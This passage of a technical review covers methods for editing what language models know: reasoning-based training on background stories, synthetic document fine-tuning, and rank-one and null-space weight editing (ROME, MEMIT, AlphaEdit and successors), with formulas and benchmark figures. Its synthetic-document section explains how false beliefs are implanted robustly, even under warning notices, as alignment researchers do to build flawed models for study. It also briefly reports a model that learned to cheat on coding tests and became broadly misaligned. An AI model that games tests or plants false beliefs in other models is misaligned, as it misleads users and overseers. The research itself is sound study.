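A model can learn a fact well enough to recite it and still fail to use it. To address this, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, trained Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B on questions that need the new fact as a middle step. The method works as follows:

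1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short story that explains the new fact and connects it to things already known.
2. The model that is to learn the fact lists related facts it already knows, and combines them with the new one to write questions. For drug A, it could ask whether the better treatment for disease D requires an infusion.
3. A filter removes questions that do not depend on the new fact.
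4. One copy of the model answers with the story in its prompt, and a second copy learns to match its output, usually without seeing the story (a form of distillation).

In one test, Gao and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B realistic changes, such as a new chief executive, and then asked questions that each required two or three of the new facts. With step-by-step reasoning, the model answered 99.0 percent correctly. It scored 84.4 percent when trained the same way on direct questions about each fact, and 37.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on answers to direct questions, even though that fine-tuning had taught it the individual facts almost perfectly.

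Implausible changes were less stable. On a second dataset, with claims such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, a Qwen3 model trained only on final answers got 89.0 percent of the reasoning questions right when it answered immediately, but 43.6 percent when it reasoned step by step. In some cases it produced the new fact, labeled it fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the first copy's reasoning as well as its answers raised the step-by-step score to 83.0 percent.

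When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare one-sentence facts, both recall and reasoning became substantially worse. The copy with the bare fact in its prompt sometimes wrote that it had to go along with a claim that conflicted with reality, and the second copy learned to treat the claim the same way. A scientific paper has an advantage over a bare fact because it includes background for its finding.

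### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning extends the same idea to thousands of documents of the kinds found in ordinary training data. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted in AI alignment research, where researchers use it to build models with deliberately planted flaws for study. Most of the evidence about the method therefore comes from training models on false claims.

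Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built on a procedure that Anthropic researchers had published earlier that year. Applied to drug A, their version would run as follows:

1. Write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. Here it would cover both trials, their sizes and dates, and the reasons they might disagree.
2. List types of document that might mention the claim, such as journal articles, news reports and textbook chapters.
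3. For each type, list specific ideas, such as a newsletter telling hospital pharmacists to expect more demand for drug A.
4. Write a draft for each idea. The drafts average about 500 tokens.
5. Have a model criticize and revise each draft once. A second revision brought no further benefit.
6. Put the same short tag at the start of every document and mask it, which means leaving its tokens out of S in the loss.
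7. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
8. Train on the mixture with the usual next-token loss. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, typically at rank 64.

Steps 6 and 7 are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers. Every generated document begins with the tag, so the model can learn to raise the topic only when the tag is present.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents and added 40,000 web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model. At those prices, covering all 6,196 treatment comparisons in MedKIT would cost roughly $100,000 to $500,000, excluding training. Smaller sets may be enough, since models usually began to adopt a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

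Stating the claim directly in the documents and keeping to the universe context helped a lot, but making the documents more realistic helped little. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more prompts to write them barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related reasoning. This tests the effect of variety more directly than the SPA comparison does.

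### Four grades of false claim

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in ordinary training. They call this belief depth, and measure it by whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembles that for true statements. They tested 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B:

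| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

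The after-cutoff claims resemble novel updates, since nothing in the training data contradicts them. The other grades resemble contradicting updates.

The researchers compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit needs short facts, so they broke each universe context into single-sentence claims.

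**Generality.** Prompting and document training both led the model to apply claims in related tasks, though less reliably for egregious claims. To test one egregious claim, that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often taught the model one aspect of a claim without the rest, perhaps partly because a detailed account is hard to cut into short facts.

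**Robustness.** The researchers challenged the model in three ways. They told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Prompting failed under these challenges. After document training, the model mostly kept to the claim through all three, except for some of the egregious claims. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference, and the model rarely changed its position partway through an answer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a variant of the method, which shows the model the claims in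 its prompt during training, was less resistant to pushback.

**Internal representation.** The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes still missed all five after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims, but detected most of the others. That doesn't prove the model represented the detected claims as false. The generated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

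The scoring makes these results look somewhat better than they are. The original model already favored many of the after-cutoff claims, because most of them deny surprising events that happened. The main behavioral scores also leave out ambiguous answers, so they would not detect a model that had only become unsure.

### Unlikely truths and plausible falsehoods

The less plausible a claim was to the original model, the worse document training worked. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before training explained around 60 percent of the variation in results on most measures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports similar trouble implanting implausible beliefs.

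This training was brittle when the implanted claim was an egregious falsehood, and it may also be brittle for a true finding that overturns basic knowledge, because the model learned what is plausible from older text. This is an inference, since Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims only as a comparison for their probes. For example, a model trained only on medical text from before the 1980s would probably treat it as implausible that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, and it might apply the finding in one answer and reject it in another.

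Most findings are less disruptive than that. The 2026 trial contradicts one small study but is consistent with the rest of pharmacology, so it probably belongs with the claims that document training implanted well. A developer could check by measuring the probability the model assigns to the result before training. If that probability is very low, adding new documents rather than repeating existing ones should help. The model's agreement with one egregious claim about programming fell from 80 to 50 percent when it was trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, with the amount of training held constant.

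Even a claim that passes these tests may not change what the model does later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented cheating on flawed coding tests as acceptable. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat. The model endorsed the view that such cheating was acceptable, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat.

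Training can also easily implant plausible false claims. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the documents worked almost equally well whether they cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The researchers also put a notice on every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The original model could recognize such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as without the notice. If this carries over to real papers, a retraction notice at the top of a withdrawn study would do little to stop a model from learning its result. Someone therefore has to check the source before generating any documents, because training will not filter out fraudulent results.

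## Rewriting chosen weights to change one fact

Llama 3.3 70B needed thousands of generated documents to adopt one claim. Weight editing needs only a sentence stating the new fact and a calculation. Researchers call its most studied form locate-then-edit, and it has four steps:

1. Find the layers that matter when the model recalls the fact.
2. Compute a key, the vector that represents the fact's subject inside one of those layers.
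3. Search for a value, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it.
4. Solve for the smallest change to the layer's weights that makes the key return the value.

For the invented trial's triple, (disease D, best treated with, drug B → drug A), a suitable prompt is "The best treatment for disease D is".

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both causal tracing, the usual way of locating a fact, and the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Causal tracing runs one prompt through the model three times:

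1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "drug B". The researcher records the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "disease D" before the first layer. The probability of "drug B" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one recorded vector back in its place and lets the computation continue.

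If restoring a vector brings back much of the lost probability, that vector carried information the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the information passes.

In GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token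 of its name.

### Computing the key and the value

In the feed-forward formula given earlier, let k be the list of scores after applying f, and let W be the transpose of V, so that it multiplies k from the left. ROME treats k as the key and Wk as the value, and changes only W.

To find the key for disease D, ROME feeds the name to the model after each of 50 short random prefixes, reads k at the last token of the name, and averages the results. Averaging makes the key less dependent on the preceding text. ROME does not use the relation, "best treated with", to compute the key.

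The relation and the new answer go into the value. With all the weights fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector v that would make the model answer "drug A" if the layer produced it at that token. It minimizes

loss(v) = −log p("drug A" | prompt, v) + drift(v)

The drift term measures how much v changes the model's predictions after the words "disease D is a". It helps preserve the model's general representation of the disease. The term is needed because v replaces the layer's whole output for disease D, which may also contain information about symptoms and causes. However, the term measures changes for only that one prompt.

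### The smallest change that fits

Many changes to W would make k return v, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's other contents. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of existing knowledge, and let C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the covariance of those keys without subtracting their mean. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

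A change Δ shifts the outputs for the old keys by ΔK₀. ROME minimizes the sum of the squared shifts, subject to (W + Δ)k = v. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔC = Lkᵀ, so Δ = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where L is a vector still to be found. Putting this Δ into the constraint gives L(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = v − Wk. The solution is therefore

new W = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator of L is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer currently returns. Every row of the weight change is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k, which is why the method has "rank one" in its name.

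In an example layer with two dimensions, W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The old keys are (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so C = diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make k = (1, 1) return v = (1, 2).

- The gap v − Wk is (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1).
- C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and its product with k is 1.25.
- L is (0, 1) / 1.25 = (0, 0.8).
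- The change L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).

The new W is [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]]. It returns (1, 2) for the new key, as required. For the old key (1, 0) it now returns (1, 0.2), a shift of 0.2, and for (0, 1) it returns (0, 1.8), a shift of 0.8. The shift is larger in the direction that fewer old keys use. Without C, both outputs would shift by 0.5, and the total squared error over the five old keys would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

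Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a benchmark they built from 21,919 false statements. They changed one fact at a time and checked whether the model now found the new answer more probable than the old one. They also checked similar subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. For GPT-2 XL the results were:

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
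|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to new wordings, and ROME largely avoided both problems. ROME's edits were still weaker in new wordings, where the new answer led the old one by an average of 63 percentage points, compared with 98 in the original wording. Fifteen volunteers found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models given limited fine-tuning, but more consistent with the new fact. These edits contradict what the model had learned, so they resemble the drug trial more than a novel update does.

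### Editing many facts in one batch

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME's formula from one key to thousands. Its method, MEMIT, places the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and their values in V₁, then looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error over the old and new pairs.

The derivation assumes that W already fits the old pairs as well as possible, which means that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. The best fit to all the pairs must satisfy the same condition with the new ones included:

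(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gaps, leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again an estimate of K₀K₀ᵀ, this time multiplied by a weight the user chooses, typically 15,000. A larger weight protects old knowledge better but makes new facts harder to write.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not require the new key to return exactly the new value. In the two-dimensional example, with each old and new pair counted once, the methods compare as follows:

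| Method | New W | Output for (1, 1) | Shift of (1, 0) | Shift of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]] | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT | [[1, 0], [0.11, 1.44]] | (1, 1.56) | 0.11 | 0.44 |

MEMIT moves 56 percent of the way to the target and does 56 percent of the damage. Counting the new pair ten times would move it 93 percent of the way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that ROME is the limit of this objective as the weight on new facts grows without bound. A third method, AlphaEdit, is the opposite limit, in which the weight on old facts grows without bound.

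MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. The update works upward through them:

1. For each fact, find the vector at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would produce the new answer. The difference from the current vector is the gap to close.
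2. At layer 3, compute the keys and use the batch formula to write one sixth of the gap.
3. Run the model again, since changing layer 3 has altered the keys and vectors above it.
4. At layer 4, write one fifth of the remaining gap, at layer 5 one quarter, and so on. Layer 8 gets whatever is left.

If every layer wrote its share exactly, and nothing above altered it, each would supply a sixth of the original gap.

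Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J in one batch. The model then answered 96.7 percent of the questions about those facts correctly, and 89.7 percent of reworded versions. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. With fine-tuning instead of MEMIT, the model answered 69.6 percent of the questions about the edited facts correctly. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it answered 21.0 percent correctly and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9 percent, an example of the collapse that a long series of edits can cause.

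### Projecting the edit away from old keys

MEMIT trades damage to old facts against success with new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. If the old keys use only some of the directions in which a vector can point, an edit that acts only on the other directions cannot change what W returns for them. Those unused directions form the null space of the old keys. AlphaEdit finds it as follows:

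1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as K₀, and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Split this matrix into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the old keys use it.
3. Put the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero into a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes every part of it outside the null space.
4. Use ΔP as the change to the weights instead of Δ. Since PK₀ = 0, the edited matrix returns (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the same outputs as before.

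With the old keys protected in this way, the objective no longer needs a term for them. Fang and colleagues add penalties for disturbing earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ, and for making a large change. The result is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

If all the old keys in the two-dimensional example lie along (1, 0), the direction (0, 1) is free, P is diag(0, 1), and the edit can change only the second column of W. To make (1, 1) return (1, 2), the edit adds 1 to the bottom right entry. The edited matrix is diag(1, 2), and the old key (1, 0) still returns (1, 0). With the penalty on large changes included, as in the formula above, the edited matrix is instead diag(1, 1.5). The key (1, 1) then returns (1, 1.5), halfway to the target, and (1, 0) still returns (1, 0).

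ROME would give nearly the same answer here. If C were diag(4, 0.01), ROME would add about 0.002 and 0.998 to the bottom row, because multiplying by C⁻¹ already shifts the change toward directions that old keys rarely use. In theory, AlphaEdit makes the 0.002 exactly zero.

After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. On GPT-J, the figures were 99.8 and 98.6 percent, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit runs in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got almost the same scores. But the edited models wrote partly incoherent text, and the researchers could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it. Comparing the probabilities of two answers would not reveal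 this problem.

The method also failed on some newer designs. It reached 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 percent on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the running total, but the search for v assumes the model adds this output unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this mismatch explains the failure. The edits had almost no effect on Phi-3, which stores some of its weight matrices in fused form.

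### Why the null space leaks

The null space that AlphaEdit needs hardly exists in real models. The keys from 100,000 facts normally span every direction, so every eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is above zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. PK₀ is then small but not zero, so each edit slightly changes some old outputs.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose one old key is (0, 0.05). It adds only 0.0025 to K₀K₀ᵀ, which is below the threshold, so AlphaEdit treats its direction as free to change. The edited matrix diag(1, 2) then returns (0, 0.1) for this key instead of (0, 0.05), a small absolute change that doubles the output.

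Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured this leakage in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits made one after another. It kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. This is less strange than it sounds, because MEMIT penalizes every change to old outputs, while AlphaEdit removes that penalty on the assumption that the projection makes it unnecessary. Their repair, BetaEdit, puts the penalty back while keeping the projection:

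ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)P)⁻¹

Here λ₁ sets how strongly to protect old outputs, and λ₂ limits the size of the change. BetaEdit also recomputes P from time to time so that it covers facts added by earlier edits.

Another gap is that the projection protects only directions that matter for the 100,000 sampled facts, which might not include any about a rare disease. Even in AlphaEdit's own tests, the share of similar subjects for which Llama-3-8B still preferred the right answer fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent. These subjects probably have keys close to those of the edited ones, so an edit to one also affects the other.

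Combining edits from several organizations can undo the protection as well. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers hospitals that each edit a shared model but cannot show one another their edits. Each hospital's change may stay inside the null space, but a standard merging rule multiplies the changes by matrices that can rotate them out of it. In GPT-2 XL, up to 14 percent of the merged change, measured by norm, fell outside the null space, and edit success dropped from 97 to 80 percent. Using merging weights that match AlphaEdit's formula fixed most of the problem.

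### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Meng, Bau and colleagues took ROME's success as support for causal tracing. They tried edits at every layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. The edits generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, it should also predict the best layer for editing each one.

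Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing where a model stores a fact does not help predict which layer is best to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as late as layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still changed them. At layer 6, ROME's default, a stronger tracing effect was associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

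These percentages need some care because ROME achieved at least 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the failures at the last layer probably account for much of the layer effect. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for reworded prompts and similar subjects, with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks that seem better suited to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the layer did.

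They suggest that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the old answer passes through the model, but editing depends on where a new answer can be inserted, which may be possible in many places.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Later evidence supports this choice, though perhaps for a different reason. In the BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues made 300 edits to Llama-3-8B. The edits succeeded 96.8 percent of the time when the key came from the subject's last token, and 54.7 percent when it came from the prompt's last token. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so different facts get similar keys and overwrite one another. The subject's name may work well mainly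 because it gives each fact a distinct key.

Whole layers may also be too coarse a unit for tracing. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders, extra networks that re-express a feed-forward layer's work as a small number of active features. It traces which features led to the old answer and edits only the ones active at the subject's last token. After 1,000 successive edits, SCAN scored higher than MEMIT and AlphaEdit on almost every measure. However, SCAN also leaves the model's own weights alone and applies a stored correction only when a new prompt activates similar features. Applying corrections selectively could account for much of the improvement, so the result doesn't settle whether finer tracing helps. For ROME and MEMIT, it is safer to choose a layer by trying several on a set of practice edits.

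### What the triple leaves out

All of these methods start from a triple of subject, relation and object. Suppose the 2026 trial reported that adults with newly diagnosed disease D lived a median of 31 months on drug A and 25 months on drug B. The hazard ratio was 0.80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94), so patients on drug A died at about 80 percent of the rate of those on drug B. The edit keeps only "disease D, best treated with, drug A".

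| Part of the finding | In the trial report | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Newly diagnosed adults | The same answer for children, or for patients whose disease has returned |
| Endpoint | Survival | "Best" could also mean fewer side effects or a lower cost |
| Uncertainty | The death rate could plausibly be 6 to 32 percent lower | The search for v pushes "drug A" toward a probability of 1, however strong the evidence |
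| Source | The 2026 trial | No link between the answer and the trial |
| Earlier result | The 2019 trial favored drug B | Drug B becomes less probable, with no record of why older papers recommended it |

A model edited to state a new fact without its source can generate false details about it. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng, Bau and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, the model will produce related claims that are plausible but probably false. A model edited to prefer drug A could fabricate a trial to justify the answer, because the edit contains no information about the real one.

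The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Changing the model's answer to "Which disease does drug A treat best?" would likewise need its own edit. Conclusions that depend on the new fact often stay unchanged too.

A developer could try to keep more of the finding by splitting it into several edits, but Slocum and colleagues got poor results when they did this for AlphaEdit. The two drug trials show one reason this is hard. MEMIT does not accept two different objects for the same subject and relation, so "best treated with" cannot lead to both drugs. Using two relations, "drug favored in the 2019 trial" and "drug favored in the 2026 trial", would avoid that conflict. But the key comes from the subject's name alone, so both edits would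 have the same key, and a matrix returns only one output for each key. If the edits call for different values, the least-squares solution aims for their average, which may express neither result properly. Liu and colleagues list several edits to one subject among BetaEdit's weaknesses. They also list long prompts that mention several subjects, and almost any sentence comparing two treatments mentions more than one subject.

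Making each trial the subject avoids the clash. "The 2019 trial in disease D" and "the 2026 trial in disease D" would have different keys because the words before their last token differ. Both results could then be stored with their sources. But a doctor who asks for the best treatment for disease D mentions neither trial, so the question may not produce either key, and the model could keep recommending drug B.

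## What happens when thousands of weight edits accumulate

New findings keep arriving, so a developer who relies on weight editing will change the same matrices repeatedly. MEMIT can write thousands of facts in one batch, but it fails much sooner when it adds them in sequence. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. For about ten rounds, the edits worked and the model's scores on standard language tests held up. Both then got worse, and by round 20 almost nothing worked. Researchers call this sequential collapse.

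Models also lose earlier edits as new ones are added. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The model initially answered well on the first batch but quickly lost those answers, and later batches were less successful even when first added.

### Why the weights grow

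Collapse usually comes with a sharp rise in the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In one GPT-J layer, Zhang and colleagues measured a norm of 105.5 before editing, 5,590 after 2,000 MEMIT edits and 20,947 after 10,000. The sum of the absolute weights rose only about sixfold, so a small share of the weights accounts for most of the norm's growth.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, attribute the growth to a feedback loop. For a ROME edit without the covariance matrix C, they derive

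‖new W‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v is the target value and Wk is the value the layer currently returns. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, W is the identity matrix, k is (1, 1) and v is (1, 2). The squared norm rises from 2 to 3.5, because (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. An edit therefore enlarges the matrix whenever the target is longer than the current value.

The search for v starts from the matrix's current output and adds a correction. As the matrix grows, its outputs get longer, and so does the next v. If each edit increased the matrix's squared norm by 0.1 percent, it would reach 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000. Liu and colleagues found roughly this compounding pattern in Llama-3 and GPT-J. The pattern may not continue through a whole sequence of edits, since the GPT-J norm that Zhang and colleagues measured rose 53-fold over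 the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant limits

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on this growth, assuming that the keys and the gaps between desired and current values never exceed a fixed size.

| Treatment of earlier edits | Methods | Limit on growth after t edits |
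|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | ROME, MEMIT | Proportional to t |
| Protects their keys | AlphaEdit | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| Gives the same weights as one batch of all t edits | Batch-equivalent editing | Constant |

The difference comes from the matrix of protected keys, whose inverse scales each edit. MEMIT protects the same original keys every time, so its thousandth edit can be as large as its first. AlphaEdit adds each edited key to the matrix, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, t. This limits edit t to about 1/t the size of the first, so the limit on the total change is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which grows like log t. With all constants set to 1, the limits on the total change after 10,000 edits would be 10,000 for MEMIT, about 10 for AlphaEdit and 1 for batch-equivalent editing.

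Batch-equivalent editing keeps running totals, which it updates with

new Δ = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here Δ is the total change so far, r is the gap measured on a saved copy of the original weights, and A is the matrix of protected keys, including the new one. Subtracting Δk removes what earlier edits already contribute for this key. The method can therefore add findings one at a time and end with the same weights as a single large batch would produce.

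The linear limit assumes that the gaps stay below a fixed size. The feedback loop breaks this assumption, which is why growth can compound despite the limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail close to collapse. When they modified MEMIT to protect earlier edits, the norm rose sharply after about 6,000 edits, despite the logarithmic limit.

A test of batch-equivalent MEMIT applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. The share of edits for which the new answer was the most probable one fell only from 98.8 percent after 1,000 edits to 91.3 percent after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. But the model gave the new answer to only 49.0 percent of the paraphrase prompts, and locality, already down to 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits, fell to 8.8 percent. Also, editing one at a time gives exactly the same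 result as a single batch only if the edited layers do not affect one another's keys and gaps, which they do in standard MEMIT.

Several other methods, such as RECT and PRUNE, trim each update after an editor has computed it. According to the analysis, they have the same growth limit as the editor they modify. They kept a version of AlphaEdit that did not account for earlier edits working for a few hundred edits at most.

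### Anchoring the norm and protecting the main directions

Norm anchoring breaks the feedback loop by giving every target the same length:

v ← τv / ‖v‖

The length τ comes from trial edits on the original model. If the matrix has grown so much that Wk is longer than τ, the next edit makes it smaller. On Llama-3-8B, this delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits, did not collapse within the full sequence of 20,877. Liu and colleagues also measured success at the point where each unmodified editor collapsed, and found that the average across four editors rose from 51.9 to 89.3 percent. That increase therefore compares working models with collapsed ones.

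The spectral method, REVIVE, protects certain directions instead. Any weight matrix can be written as W = Σ σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where each term takes the part of the input along bᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs it along aᵢ. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices from only the terms with the largest σᵢ, which made up 5 percent of the total of all σᵢ. The model kept about 63 percent of its performance on language tests. Random changes of equal size did more harm in these leading directions than in those with small σᵢ. During the 2,000 MEMIT edits, the leading directions turned until they were almost perpendicular to the originals.

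REVIVE writes each proposed update as a sum of terms aᵢbⱼᵀ and deletes every term that involves a leading direction. The table gives CounterFact results for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues made their edits in batches of 100, and Liu and colleagues made theirs one at a time.

| Method | Edits | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
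|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 20,877 | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Norm anchoring | 20,877 | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

Choosing between the two answers at random would give a score of 50 percent, so MEMIT and AlphaEdit came close to failing completely. Both remedies preserved the new facts, but the score for similar subjects still fell from 90 percent to about 60 percent. A long series of drug edits could therefore unintentionally change the model's answers about related diseases.

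The benefit also varies between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, norm anchoring raised the preference for new answers from AlphaEdit's 84.6 percent to 90.4 percent, but lowered it from 58.4 to 55.1 percent when prompts were reworded. With REVIVE, Llama-3-8B kept an average of 86 percent of its performance on language tests after 10,000 edits. The GPT-J norm was 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 with MEMIT alone. REVIVE limits both growth and rotation, so we can't tell from its success which of them causes the collapse.

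### How earlier tests flattered editors

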